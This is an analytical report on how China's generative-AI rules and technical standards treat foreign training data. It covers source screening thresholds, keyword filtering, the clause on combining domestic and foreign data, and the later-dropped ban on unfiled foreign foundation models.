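# How China's generative AI rules treat foreign training data and the values it may carry

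## The rules and the worry about foreign training data

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The large language models behind chatbots learn to do this from training data, mostly huge collections of existing text, and they pick up some of its writers' opinions and assumptions. Chinese developers train their models on Chinese text and on text from abroad, much of it in English. Since August 2023, they have had to ensure that their public services uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values. How do Chinese rules treat the values in foreign training text?

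Chinese academics have written a good deal about the danger that a model trained largely on foreign text will pick up foreign political and cultural values (foreign-corpus value bias). This concern is much harder to find in the rules.

### The rules and their legal force

The binding text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (the Interim Measures). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued it in July 2023 with six other bodies, including the ministries of education, industry and public security, and it took effect on 15 August. Under Article 21, the authorities can punish a provider under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws don't cover a violation, the authorities can issue a warning, order corrections and, if the provider refuses, suspend the service.

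The Interim Measures have only 24 articles, which are not detailed enough for a developer to build a compliance programme from them alone. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied the detail on 29 February 2024, when it released TC260-003, "Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service". TC260-003 is a technical document supporting the Interim Measures. It ranks below a national standard, and it carries no penalties of its own. CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy texts, counted more than 30 named risks in it. Some, such as copyright infringement and algorithmic bias, would be familiar in any country. Other parts of the document are specific to China's censored internet, such as the guidelines on answering questions about the country's political system.

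TC260-003 later became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (the 2025 standard). A draft went out for comment in May 2024, the final text followed in April 2025, and the standard has been in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, so companies have no general legal duty to follow it. CSET thought it was unclear how closely Chinese AI companies would follow such standards while rushing to release new models.

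Both documents carry practical weight because of the filing requirement. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", in the translation hosted by the policy archive behind AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). A chatbot open to everyone would probably qualify. The provider submits its assessment to the authorities before it offers the service, and TC260-003 sets out what that assessment should cover. A company that ignored the recommended requirements would therefore have to find another way to satisfy the officials reviewing its filing, and few would want to try. Ito and Takaguchi report in *Innovation and Censorship of Large Language Models in China* that the Chinese government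 had registered 117 models by the end of March 2024.

These rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. The exemption was new in the final text. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) pointed out in *Balance and Development*, a note from the law firm Han Kun, that it lightened the burden on developers during research and reassured firms that wanted the technology for internal use. So a laboratory can train an experimental model on any mixture of Chinese and foreign text without falling under the Interim Measures, which cover the model's training data only once someone offers the model to the public.

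### Values and training data in the Interim Measures

Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold core socialist values, but does not list them. The Party sorts the twelve values into three groups: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law for society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness for the individual. Several of these words could appear in a Western constitution, so distinguishing Chinese values from foreign ones depends on how the Party interprets the words. In *China's New AI Regulations*, an article about the April 2023 draft in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Irene Zhang (2023) expected the CAC to interpret the values according to its political priorities of the day.

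Article 4 then lists, in far more concrete terms, what a service must not generate: incitement to subvert the state or split the country, harm to the national image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and false and harmful information.

The April 2023 draft was stricter on several of these points. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) gives the draft in Chinese and English.

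| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values (Art. 4) | Generated content "shall reflect" them | Those who provide or use a service must "uphold" them |
| Forbidden content (Art. 4) | Includes anything that may upset the economic or social order | Drops that phrase; adds harm to national security and to the national image |
| Data sources (Art. 7) | The provider answers for their legality | The provider must use data and foundation models from lawful sources |
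| Data quality (Art. 7) | The provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | The provider must take effective measures to increase them |

The draft rule in the first row required every answer to express the values, which, taken literally, included even a recipe or a piece of code. The final text instead places a general duty on providers and users and lists things that a model must not produce. The requirement in the last row was also relaxed. No company could guarantee the truth of trillions of words, and Zhang called the draft's demand a "herculean task". The final text requires effective measures, which a company can show it has taken.

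Neither version ties core socialist values to training data. The first paragraph of Article 4 is about what a service generates. Training data comes up in the second paragraph, which requires providers to take effective measures against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health when they choose data, design algorithms and build models. That paragraph is about prejudice against groups of people and doesn't mention political outlook, so it would be a stretch, though conceivable, for an official to use the word "nationality" against a dataset full of hostile writing about China.

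Article 7 is the main provision on training data. It covers lawful sources, data quality, intellectual property and consent for the use of personal information. Its mention of "diversity" has the most bearing on foreign text, but the Interim Measures don't define the word. A developer could argue that mixing languages and countries makes a dataset more diverse, while an official could object that a dataset made up mostly of English web pages lacks diversity. Zhang passed on a suggestion by another newsletter writer, Kevin Xu, that the vagueness may be deliberate because it gives the CAC more room to inspect training data. During an inspection, Article 19 requires providers to explain the source, scale and type of their data.

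Under Article 6, the state is to promote public platforms for training data, open up government data in an orderly way and expand the supply of high-quality public data. It is also to encourage the use of "safe and reliable" chips, software and data resources. One can read "safe and reliable" as a preference for domestic suppliers, though the article does not make that link.

The Interim Measures do not mention foreign training data, foreign languages or foreign values in any of their 24 articles. Three articles deal with other foreign matters. Article 6 calls for international exchange and cooperation on equal terms. Article 20 requires the CAC to have other agencies take technical measures against services from abroad that break the rules, and Article 23 requires foreign investors to obey the investment laws. All three concern companies and governments, and none applies to a Chinese company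 that trains on English text.

Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem by measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. These duties apply whether the model learned the material from a foreign website or a Chinese one.

The government's official *Q&A on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* does not mention the worry about imported values either. It lists the problems that justify regulation as false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and bias and discrimination. The fear of imported values may well lie behind some of these, and "bias" is a broad term, but the officials did not say so explicitly. More specific provisions on foreign sources begin with TC260-003, which has a clause on combining them with domestic ones.

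### The worry in Chinese writing

Scholars, state researchers and one large company have explicitly described the worry about foreign training data. None of them is a regulator, though some work for institutions close to the government.

Warnings about foreign training data often begin with the shortage of Chinese text. Wang and Zhi work at the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under the industry ministry. In *Promoting High-Quality AI Datasets and the Use of Data Resources* (2024), they put Chinese at 1.3% of the text on the world's websites and English at 59.8%. They also put Chinese at 4.8% of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that developers around the world use for training. They concluded that Chinese models' thinking will lean Western because the models rely mainly on open English datasets.

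The 1.3% matches a figure that Wang and Zhi took from Web Technology Surveys, a company that tracks which languages websites use. It found that the Chinese share fell from 4.3% in 2013 to 1.3% in 2024. This is a share of websites, and a three-page site counts as much as an online encyclopedia, so it is a poor measure of how much Chinese text exists. They gave neither a source nor a date for the 4.8%. Li, Feng and Huang (2025), in *Breaking through "Data Bottleneck" of AI Large Models*, estimated that there is about eight times as much English text and data as Chinese, while the website figures would imply a ratio of 46. Chinese is scarce online by any of these counts, but the 1.3% does not measure the share of Chinese in a model's training data.

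Part of the shortage has domestic causes. Wang and Zhi blamed Chinese internet users' move to mobile apps, whose owners keep their data off the open web. In *Large Language Model's Training Data White Paper*, published by Alibaba's in-house think tank, Fu, Wang and colleagues blamed the authorities for relying too heavily on deletion to govern the internet, which leaves little good public text with Chinese values online.

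Fu and colleagues also made the most careful version of the argument about values. They denied that a general lack of Chinese text holds Chinese models back, because facts such as the laws of physics are the same in English and machine translation can fill those gaps. Translation does not solve the problem for text that expresses values. A language model reproduces the patterns of its sources, so a model trained mainly on one society's opinions will tend towards those opinions, and an English editorial still expresses the same opinions after a perfect translation into Chinese. On this view, developers need more classical literature, books and mainstream Chinese media. Alibaba has an interest in this conclusion because it trains models and wants easier access to data. The distinction between facts and values is still useful because it narrows the worry to a fraction of the foreign text.

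Li Dong, a senior engineer at the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy, put the case in openly political terms in *Thoughts on Building a Chinese AI Corpus with Chinese Characteristics for the New Era* (2024). Li argued that a model's political stance depends mainly on the content of its corpus, or training text. Li feared that Chinese users of ChatGPT would come to doubt their own culture, and that "universal values" and "historical nihilism" (the Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its history) would spread into public debate. Li proposed a national corpus with strict political checks on everything that enters it.

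Li is mostly alarmed about foreign products used in China. About half a year later, Li Xingteng and colleagues at Zhejiang University and the University of Science and Technology of China extended the concern to Chinese models trained on foreign text. They wrote that Chinese developers have to rely on foreign datasets and that models trained on English corpora "inevitably" fit mainstream Western values better. Neither article contains an experiment. The second article cites the Alibaba white paper when it calls for more text with Chinese values, so these sources are not fully independent of one another.

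At the Beijing Institute of Technology in March 2023, Zhang, Li and Li tested ChatGPT on nine Chinese datasets for their paper *ChatGPT Performance Evaluation on Chinese Language and Risk Measures*. ChatGPT beat WeLM, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, at summarising news, but it did badly on questions it had to answer from memory. On one set of these questions, it got 16.5% right, against 24.1% for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, and it named Yao Ming, a man, as the first Chinese woman to play in the American women's basketball league.

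These scores measure language skill and factual knowledge. The team also made two separate political complaints about ChatGPT, writing that it produced a large amount of "biased commentary about China" and did not evade political questions about the country (Pierson and Wang, *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, The New York Times, August 2026). Bias may come from the training text, but a willingness to answer shows only that nobody trained or filtered the model to refuse. OpenAI has updated ChatGPT many times since the team's evaluation.

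A study in *Nature* that Pierson and Wang describe offers better evidence that training text shapes political answers. Researchers asked American chatbots questions such as "Is China an autocracy?" in English and Chinese, and the answers in Chinese tended to be far more favourable to Beijing. They say the likely reason is that the models depend heavily on state media for their Chinese-language information. This supports Li Dong's basic claim, though here Chinese text is influencing American models. It also complicates the fear that training mostly on English makes a model Western. The same model can lean one way in English and another in Chinese, so the share of foreign text in the training data is a weak guide to what a Chinese user will read.

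## Screening training data for prohibited content

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), better known as TC260-003, set out the procedure for screening training data. The State Administration for Market Regulation's 2025 standard of the same name kept it with small changes. Developers must look for "illegal and unhealthy information", which in practice mainly means 29 risks listed in an appendix. They apply the same procedure to Chinese and foreign text.

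### Checking sources, filtering and sampling

Before collecting data from a source, the developer checks a random sample of its content. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the developer must not collect from that source. After collection, it samples the data gathered from each source and applies the same limit. It must not train on data from any source that exceeds the limit.

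The screening result depends on what counts as a source. TC260-003 left the word undefined, while the 2025 standard defines it as a domain name, a data provider, an open-source training dataset or something similar. A developer that copies a foreign newspaper's website therefore tests that newspaper alone. A developer that downloads an archive such as Common Crawl can treat the whole archive as one source, so a site full of prohibited material has little effect on the archive's average. A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), encourages developers to define sources broadly. It requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, and it treats all text in one language as one type. If every domain name were a separate source, a developer could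 use at most 100 English websites.

Neither TC260-003 nor the 2025 standard sets a size for these source samples, and a small sample can easily be misleading. If a tenth of a website's pages contain prohibited material and the developer reads 20 pages at random, it will find at most one bad page about 39% of the time. The website would then pass, because one page in 20 is exactly 5%, which is within the limit.

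The developer must then filter all the data before training, whatever its source. It can use keywords, classifiers (machine-learning models that sort content into categories) and manual spot checks. The 2025 standard's reference method calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. The library should have at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks listed under core socialist values, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the developer can largely choose the other 7,500. Classifiers should cover all 31 risks in the standard's appendix.

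The 2025 standard does not specify which languages the keyword library must cover, and a list of Chinese keywords cannot screen an English newspaper. The companion standard fills this gap by requiring separate tools, such as keyword lists and classifiers, for each language in the data. A developer that translates text must also check that the translation is as safe as the original.

The last step is to sample the filtered data. People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and the qualified rate must be at least 96%, meaning that no more than 4% of the items contain any of the 31 risks. The developer also uses keywords, classifiers or similar tools to check at least 10% of all the data, with a qualified rate of at least 98%. The 2025 standard applies both tests separately to text, images, audio and video, whereas TC260-003 applied them to the corpus as a whole.

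The description of the technical test does not stop a developer from reusing the keyword list and classifiers that filtered the data, and those tools will find little that they missed the first time. The manual test is more independent because a reader can recognise a prohibited argument that contains no listed keyword.

A filing can continue after the provider fails a test. Under TC260-003, the provider records that it does not conform, explains why and describes how it plans to meet the requirement. It is then assessed overall as partially meeting the requirements, and the authorities decide how to respond.

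### An example: a foreign news archive

A foreign news archive of one million articles might contain 40,000, or 4%, with something on the list of risks. If the developer's samples reflect that share, the archive passes both source tests, and the developer can keep and filter it. A filter that catches 90% of those articles, and removes nothing else, leaves 4,000 of them among 964,000 articles, or about 0.4%. If it catches only a quarter, it leaves 30,000 among 990,000, or about 3.0%.

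The final manual check samples 4,000 items and allows up to 160 to fail. If 5% of the corpus would fail, a sample would contain 200 failures on average, and only about two samples in a thousand would contain 160 or fewer. A corpus with a true failure rate of 4% has about a 50% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 3.5% passes about 96% of the time. A developer that accepted only sources just under the 5% limit and didn't filter them would therefore almost certainly fail. The source tests remove the worst sources, but the developer has to rely on filtering to remove prohibited content from the rest.

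Even the poorly filtered archive, with 3.0% prohibited content, would almost always pass the manual test. It should fail the technical test, which allows only 2%, but the tools that missed the prohibited articles during filtering would probably miss them again.

The result also depends on what counts as an "item", which neither document defines. If an item is a whole article, one prohibited paragraph is enough to fail it. If the developer splits each article into 20 paragraphs, and each failing article contains only one prohibited paragraph, the archive's failure rate before filtering falls from 4% to 0.2%.

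### What violates core socialist values

Appendix A of both documents sorts the 31 risks into five groups. Eight risks concern core socialist values, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, concern sensitive services such as medical advice, and the source tests don't cover them.

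The first group, A.1, is headed as content that violates core socialist values, but the Party's twelve values don't appear in it. It lists eight kinds of prohibited content:

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
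- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- anything else that laws and administrative regulations prohibit.

Most of the prohibited content listed in Appendix A of TC260-003 repeats Article 4 of the Interim Measures, which lists what a service must not generate. Because Appendix A also covers training data, TC260-003 connects core socialist values to training data, which the Interim Measures do not do. The screening only excludes prohibited content, so a text doesn't have to promote patriotism or harmony to pass.

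Three hypothetical essays illustrate how this screen treats foreign text. The first advises young people to choose a career for themselves, whatever their families want. That advice presupposes individualism but matches nothing on the list. The second praises multiparty elections in India and never mentions China, so it would be hard to classify as incitement against the Chinese state. The third argues that China should hold such elections too, and a developer would probably remove it under the first item. The screen is not designed to catch essays like the first two, so any number of them could stay in the corpus. If Chinese scholars are right that a model absorbs the outlook most common in its training text, those essays would pass on a foreign outlook.

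Some of the items are vague enough that officials could apply them broadly. The appendix doesn't define harm to the national image, and a strict official might apply the term to an accurate foreign report on pollution in a Chinese city. "Social stability" and "false and harmful information" are similarly vague. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024) is the draft of the companion standard. In their introduction to it, CSET's translators wrote that its idea of safety includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. This is their interpretation, and the listed items are narrower. Even under that interpretation, the essay on careers would stay in the training data.

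Developers write the keyword lists and train the classifiers, so they are the first to decide what to remove, and a cautious company may well remove more than it has to. Keyword filters are particularly crude because a scholarly history of a separatist movement contains many of the same words as a separatist pamphlet. Screening therefore probably removes a lot of foreign writing about China, including some that is neutral or friendly, and much less on other subjects.

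Removing statements from training data may still indirectly change the views a model expresses. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, a study from the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, Amed and Knockel (2025) warn that models trained on state-censored text are more likely to produce answers that align with the state. A foreign corpus that a company has filtered differs from state-censored text, but gaps in its coverage of China could have a similar effect on a model's answers about China. These gaps would have less effect on a model's assumptions about family or individual choice.

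The companion standard comes closest to testing for values in a broader sense in its rules on fine-tuning data, the more specialised material developers use after the main round of training. It recommends checking for data that conflicts with "human values" or ethics, and requires developers to use data that conforms to them when aligning a model. It doesn't define human values or equate them with the Party's list. It has no equivalent rules on values for data used in the main round, where most foreign web text would be used.

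### The blacklist and the ban on blocked information

An earlier draft, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, published in October 2023, was stricter about sources. It required each provider to blacklist any source with more than 5% illegal and unhealthy information, and the provider could not train on anything from a blacklisted source. Press coverage at the time mentioned the blacklist, including Jiang's *China proposes stricter curbs on training data and models* in the South China Morning Post. The final text, TC260-003, dropped the blacklist but kept the 5% limit. It still excludes a source over the limit, but does not stop a developer from testing that source again later.

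The draft also prohibited training on information blocked under China's cybersecurity laws. It cited Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law, under which the authorities could order that prohibited information from abroad be blocked. TC260-003 kept this ban and extended it to information blocked under regulations and policy documents. The newsletter Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* pointed out that "policies" was a vaguer basis than law.

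This clause had more potential to exclude foreign text than any other clause on screening. It had no 5% allowance, and it affected foreign websites far more than Chinese ones, because the authorities can order a Chinese website to delete a page but usually have to block a foreign one.

The ban's scope is uncertain. In *Inside China's AI Ecosystem*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, a Beijing technology worker with the pen name L-squared took it to cover everything blocked by China's internet firewall, including Wikipedia and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. That would have cut Chinese developers off from some of the most common sources of training text. But the clause refers to blocked "information", not blocked websites. On a narrower reading, it covered only the prohibited material that prompted the block, and developers could still have used a Wikipedia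 article on chemistry.

The ban is missing from the May 2024 draft of the national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024). It is also missing from the 2025 standard and the companion standard.

| | October 2023 draft | TC260-003 | May 2024 draft | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
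| Source over 5% | Goes on a blacklist | No collection or training | No collection or training | No collection or training |
| Blocked information | Banned, with reference to laws | Banned, with reference to laws, regulations and policy documents | No clause | No clause |
| Status of Appendix A | Normative | Normative | For reference | For reference |
| Manual sample | 4,000 items from the whole corpus | 4,000 items from the whole corpus | 4,000 items from the whole corpus | 4,000 items for each type of data |

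A developer that follows the 2025 standard no longer has to show that it left out blocked information. It tests a blocked website like any other source. Wikipedia, for example, would probably pass because most of its articles have nothing to do with Chinese politics.

The deletion does not amount to permission, because Article 7 of the Interim Measures still requires lawful sources and an official reviewing a filing can still object to a blocked one. The draft gives no reason for the change. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) reviewed the draft's significant changes a week after its release and did not mention this one. There is little basis for reading the deletion as a decision to welcome foreign text. The drafters may have found the ban unworkable, thought that filtering made it unnecessary, or preferred to leave legal bans to the law.

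### Doubts about the records

Much of the screening is documented only in the developer's own records. To check the source tests, an assessor under the 2025 standard reviews at least 10% of the developer's records of them. The method doesn't require a new sample from the sources. The companion standard requires more detail, including a web address for every item from the internet, and its assessors examine at least 1,000 items for each type of source, up from 100 in the 2024 draft.

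Developers usually do the assessment themselves. Bit Wise reported in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a ChinaTalk explainer on the May 2024 draft, that developers may hire an outside agency but almost none do. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements on tracing data and protecting intellectual property are hard to enforce. One likely reason is that text gets copied. If a paragraph from a blocked newspaper reaches a developer through a forum or an open dataset, even an honest record will name only that forum or dataset.

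Bit Wise also wrote that companies may be able to fake some of the documentation by using non-compliant data and concealing it from regulators. The explainer attributes this argument to L-squared, so it is not a second, independent report. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, L-squared expected that developers would probably keep using blocked sources without telling the government, and that the government would probably overlook this because it didn't want Chinese AI to fall behind. This is plausible, but L-squared did not name a company that had done it.

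The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had asked Yi-34B, an open model from the Chinese company 01.AI, about Tiananmen Square. The model described soldiers and tanks clearing the square in 1989 and gave estimates of the deaths. Its training data evidently included accounts that a strict screen would have removed. This was not necessarily a violation, since 01.AI released the model before TC260-003 existed, and Labenz used it on a foreign website. L-squared expected the company's service for Chinese customers to have more safeguards.

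Smaller companies may lack the means to comply. In *Study on constraints and policy responses for production and circulation of AI training data*, Lin (2025) found that small and medium-sized firms struggle to set up the internal controls that data regulations require. Lin also described companies producing and trading data of doubtful legality when they expect enough profit. Lin was writing mainly about copyright and personal information, but a firm that can't afford those checks is unlikely to do better at screening foreign news for harm to the national image.

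There are also reasons to take the records seriously. TC260-003 requires at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, to sign an in-house assessment, so a false one puts named managers at risk. According to Bit Wise, NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, says provincial CAC offices often demand higher scores than the standard does, though NetEase's examples concern tests of models' answers. The authorities also run their own tests on models before approving them, and questioning a chatbot is much easier than tracing the origins of its training text.

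## Combining domestic and foreign data, and using foreign models

Screening works the same way for foreign and domestic web pages. Only one clause in the 2025 standard deals specifically with foreign sources, and it concerns how a provider combines them with domestic ones. But foreign values can also reach a Chinese service without any foreign web text, because a developer can start from a foreign model or train on a foreign model's answers. The drafters wrote rules that affected both practices, but later dropped the rule that affected the first.

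### The clause on foreign sources

The clause first appeared, without conditions, in TC260's October 2023 draft, under which domestic and foreign corpora "shall be reasonably matched". Taken literally, it required every provider to use some foreign data, since a provider with only mainland text had nothing to match it with. In February 2024, TC260-003 limited the clause to providers that need foreign corpora, and the later texts kept a similar condition.

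| Text | When the clause applies | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 draft | Always | Reasonably match domestic and foreign corpora |
| TC260-003 (February 2024) | If it needs foreign corpora | Reasonably match domestic and foreign corpora |
| May 2024 draft | If it needs foreign training data | Reasonably match that data with domestic data |
| 2025 standard | If it needs foreign training data | Reasonably combine domestic and foreign data |
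| Companion standard (2025) | If it uses foreign training data | Use a reasonable proportion of domestic data in the same batch |

CSET translated the condition as "if it is necessary", which might suggest that a provider must prove it needs the data. The Chinese original, TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), uses *ruxu*, which can simply mean "if you need to". The 2025 standard's assessment method includes no check on whether the foreign data was necessary.

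The last row comes from the companion standard on training data, GB/T 45652-2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation's 2024 draft had no requirement to combine domestic and foreign data, so the drafters added this one later. It is the clearest of the five because a provider with foreign data must add domestic data, but a provider with only domestic data doesn't have to add foreign data. It also covers fine-tuning data, so even a small specialised dataset from abroad must be combined with some domestic data.

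The clause classifies sources by location, whatever their language. "Foreign" translates *jingwai*, literally "outside the borders", which here means outside mainland China. A Chinese-language newspaper from Taipei is therefore a foreign source, while the English edition of a Beijing newspaper is a domestic one. A provider could even satisfy the clause with a corpus entirely in English.

Location is harder to establish for an open-source dataset, which can count as a single source. Common Crawl is an American archive that contains pages from mainland websites, and a provider could classify those pages by the archive or by the original site. Similarly, if a Shanghai laboratory published a dataset of American web pages, a provider might count the whole dataset as domestic. The companion standard makes this harder to hide by requiring each item to keep any origin information it already carries,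 but it doesn't settle which origin counts.

Providers must also have several sources for each language in their data and for each type of data, such as text or images. TC260-003 put this requirement in the same sentence as the foreign-source clause, and TC260's May 2024 draft split them into two items. The requirement doesn't oblige providers to add languages. A developer that trains only on Chinese text needs several sources of Chinese text, and they can all be in the mainland.

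### How an assessor applies the clause

Appendix B of the 2025 standard gives a method for checking compliance, for reference only. The assessor checks whether the provider's data management rules require diverse sources, then counts the sources for each language and data type in the usage records. The assessor also checks the records for foreign data. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, the records must show either no foreign data or a reasonable proportion of domestic to foreign data within the same batch.

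Three hypothetical corpora illustrate how the foreign-source check works. The first consists of Chinese text from 20 mainland websites. It passes without the assessor having to judge any proportion. The second is 60% foreign and 40% domestic, mixed evenly throughout training. It passes if the assessor considers that ratio reasonable. The third comes from 20 websites in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States. It appears to fail because it contains no domestic data, however varied and harmless its contents are.

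No text gives a ratio of domestic to foreign data. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), the Chinese original of the 2025 standard, requires only that the proportion be *heli*, or reasonable. An official could accept 5% domestic data or insist on 50%, but could not sensibly object to too little foreign data, because a corpus with none passes. In practice, the clause requires a minimum share of domestic data, and whoever does the assessment decides what that minimum is.

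The unit of measurement is also unsettled, and it can change the result greatly. If a corpus contains a million foreign books of 100,000 words each and a million domestic social media posts of 100 words each, it is half domestic by number of items but about 0.1% domestic by number of words.

"Batch" has no definition either. In machine learning, it usually means the small group of examples a model processes before each training update. If a developer shuffles an evenly mixed corpus, nearly every such batch will contain domestic data without special effort. But the companion standard requires developers to isolate each batch's data and label it so that they can trace it, which would make more sense if a batch were a larger delivery of data.

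On either meaning, the batch requirement restricts the order of training. A developer that trains on foreign data for the first half of a project and domestic data for the second half has an even split overall, but its early batches contain no domestic data. Fu, Wang and colleagues, in *Large Language Model's Training Data White Paper*, describe a case where this could matter. Alibaba trained SeaLLM, a model for Southeast Asian languages, in stages. It began with documents in English, Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian, then turned to languages with less available text, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Most text in those languages presumably comes from abroad. A company offering such a model to the mainland public would need to add domestic data to the later stage, even though that data might do little to improve the model's Khmer.

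### Competing readings of the clause

CSET's introduction to TC260's October 2023 draft says that providers must put more foreign-language content into their training data. The draft partly supports this, because its clause was unconditional and seemed to assume that every corpus would include foreign material. But the requirement concerned foreign sources rather than foreign languages, so a provider could have met it with Chinese text from Hong Kong. The later versions don't support the claim, because they allow a provider to use no foreign data. CSET's introduction to TC260-003 omits it.

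An October 2023 MIT Technology Review article, reposted by AIPressRoom as *China's plan to judge the safety of generative AI*, described the requirement as diversification, meaning "mixing languages and formats". Diversity is the stated aim of the part about several sources, but a provider can meet that part with one language and one format. The article is also imprecise in combining the 5% limit for each source with the 4,000-item sample, which under the draft came from the whole corpus. Diversity alone can't explain the final foreign-source clause. If the drafters had wanted a mixture of domestic and foreign outlooks for its own sake, an all-domestic corpus should have failed too.

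The final wording fits better with a limit on dependence on foreign data. A provider may use any amount of foreign text if it adds enough domestic text. Such a limit would explain why providers that use foreign data must add domestic data, but not the reverse. It would be a loose limit, since the wording sets no ratio. The drafters may have worried that dependence would expose providers to a cutoff by foreign suppliers, leave models with too little knowledge of China, or give them foreign values. TC260-003 explicitly addresses continuity of supply for chips, software, tools and computing power, but not for data.

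If the clause was meant to balance values, it is poorly designed for that purpose, because an assessor checks the source and quantity of data but not its subject. A provider could satisfy the clause by pairing foreign political essays with an equal quantity of domestic weather reports, which would do nothing to offset the essays' opinions. The clause would better counter value bias from foreign data if providers happened to use domestic newspapers and books, as many probably would.

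The people who drafted the rules could clear this up, but no known statement by any of them gives value bias as the reason for the clause, and neither does any known commentary by a Chinese lawyer. TC260-003 lists the law professors Zhang Linghan and Hong Yanqing among its main drafters, and Zhang also worked on the 2025 standard. The law firm Zhong Lun (2024) warned that the ideology and values in training data can show up in ChatGPT's answers, but this was general advice about managing ChatGPT's output and doesn't explain the clause.

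Alibaba's involvement is mixed evidence that concern about value bias motivated the clause. Its cloud division helped to draft TC260-003 and co-produced the white paper in which Fu and colleagues called for more text with Chinese values, so at least one participant in the drafting was familiar with the concern. Yet the white paper doesn't mention the clause, and it recommends that regulators loosen advance restrictions on training data and control what models produce instead. A company with that position would be unlikely to push for a quota on foreign text. Value bias therefore remains a plausible but undocumented motive for the clause.

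### Foreign foundation models

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other companies can adapt. Meta's Llama models are a well-known foreign example. Anyone can download them and continue training them on their own data, which is far cheaper than training a model from scratch. The adapted model keeps much of what the original learned from Meta's training data, possibly including political and cultural assumptions.

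The October 2023 draft prohibited providers from using an unfiled foundation model even for research and development. TC260-003 narrowed this to services, requiring any service based on a third party's foundation model to use one filed with the authorities. The rule didn't mention foreign models and applied equally to unfiled Chinese ones, but it affected foreign models most because a company like Meta had little reason to file a model in China that it didn't offer to the public there.

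Bit Wise reported two interpretations of the rule. Some readers thought it barred foreign models such as Llama 3 outright. Some Chinese lawyers thought it barred running a service directly on an unfiled model, but that a provider could still get approval if it fine-tuned the model enough and showed that the result met the requirements. They didn't specify how much fine-tuning would be enough.

The strict interpretation is closer to the text. TC260-003 defined a foundation model as one that developers can adapt for many tasks, so its drafters evidently expected adaptation. A service that runs on a fine-tuned Llama is also still "based on" Llama in the ordinary sense. The lenient interpretation may have been a better guide to practice, since lawyers who handle filings have some idea of what officials accept. No public ruling settled the question.

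The May 2024 draft left the rule out, which made the dispute largely irrelevant in practice, and the 2025 standard doesn't contain it either. Geopolitechs called the deletion a clear policy shift and attributed it to objections from the Chinese AI industry and many experts. It said providers were now free to fine-tune Llama 3 and offer the result. It also found the timing odd, because the US Congress was considering legislation that could stop Chinese companies from using American open-source models while Chinese regulators were relaxing their rule.

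The filing requirement and the Interim Measures' rule on lawful sources still apply to services built on foreign models. The 2025 standard also tells providers to check their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and recommends that they disclose which foundation model they use. These provisions might reveal that a service runs on Llama or that someone has tampered with the model, but they don't involve examining the values Llama learned.

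The deletion also leaves an odd gap in the clause on foreign sources. A Chinese company that trains its own model entirely on foreign text appears to break the clause, but one that downloads a model trained abroad on the same text, then fine-tunes it on a reasonable mixture of domestic and foreign data, may comply. The second company has only the fine-tuning data, and it can't sample or list the sources of text that a foreign developer has never released.

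An official could close the gap by insisting that the original training data counts too. The 2025 standard's definition of training data includes data from the main round of training and isn't limited to rounds the provider ran itself. But a provider that started from a foreign model could then almost never produce the required records, which would bring back much of the ban the drafters had removed. The standard doesn't explain how to apply the data rules to someone else's model.

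Large Chinese companies have built on foreign models. Fu and colleagues write that Alibaba based SeaLLM on Llama 2, an earlier version of Meta's model, and they present this as an ordinary engineering choice. The Interim Measures wouldn't have applied to SeaLLM if Alibaba had offered it only outside mainland China.

### Training on a foreign model's answers

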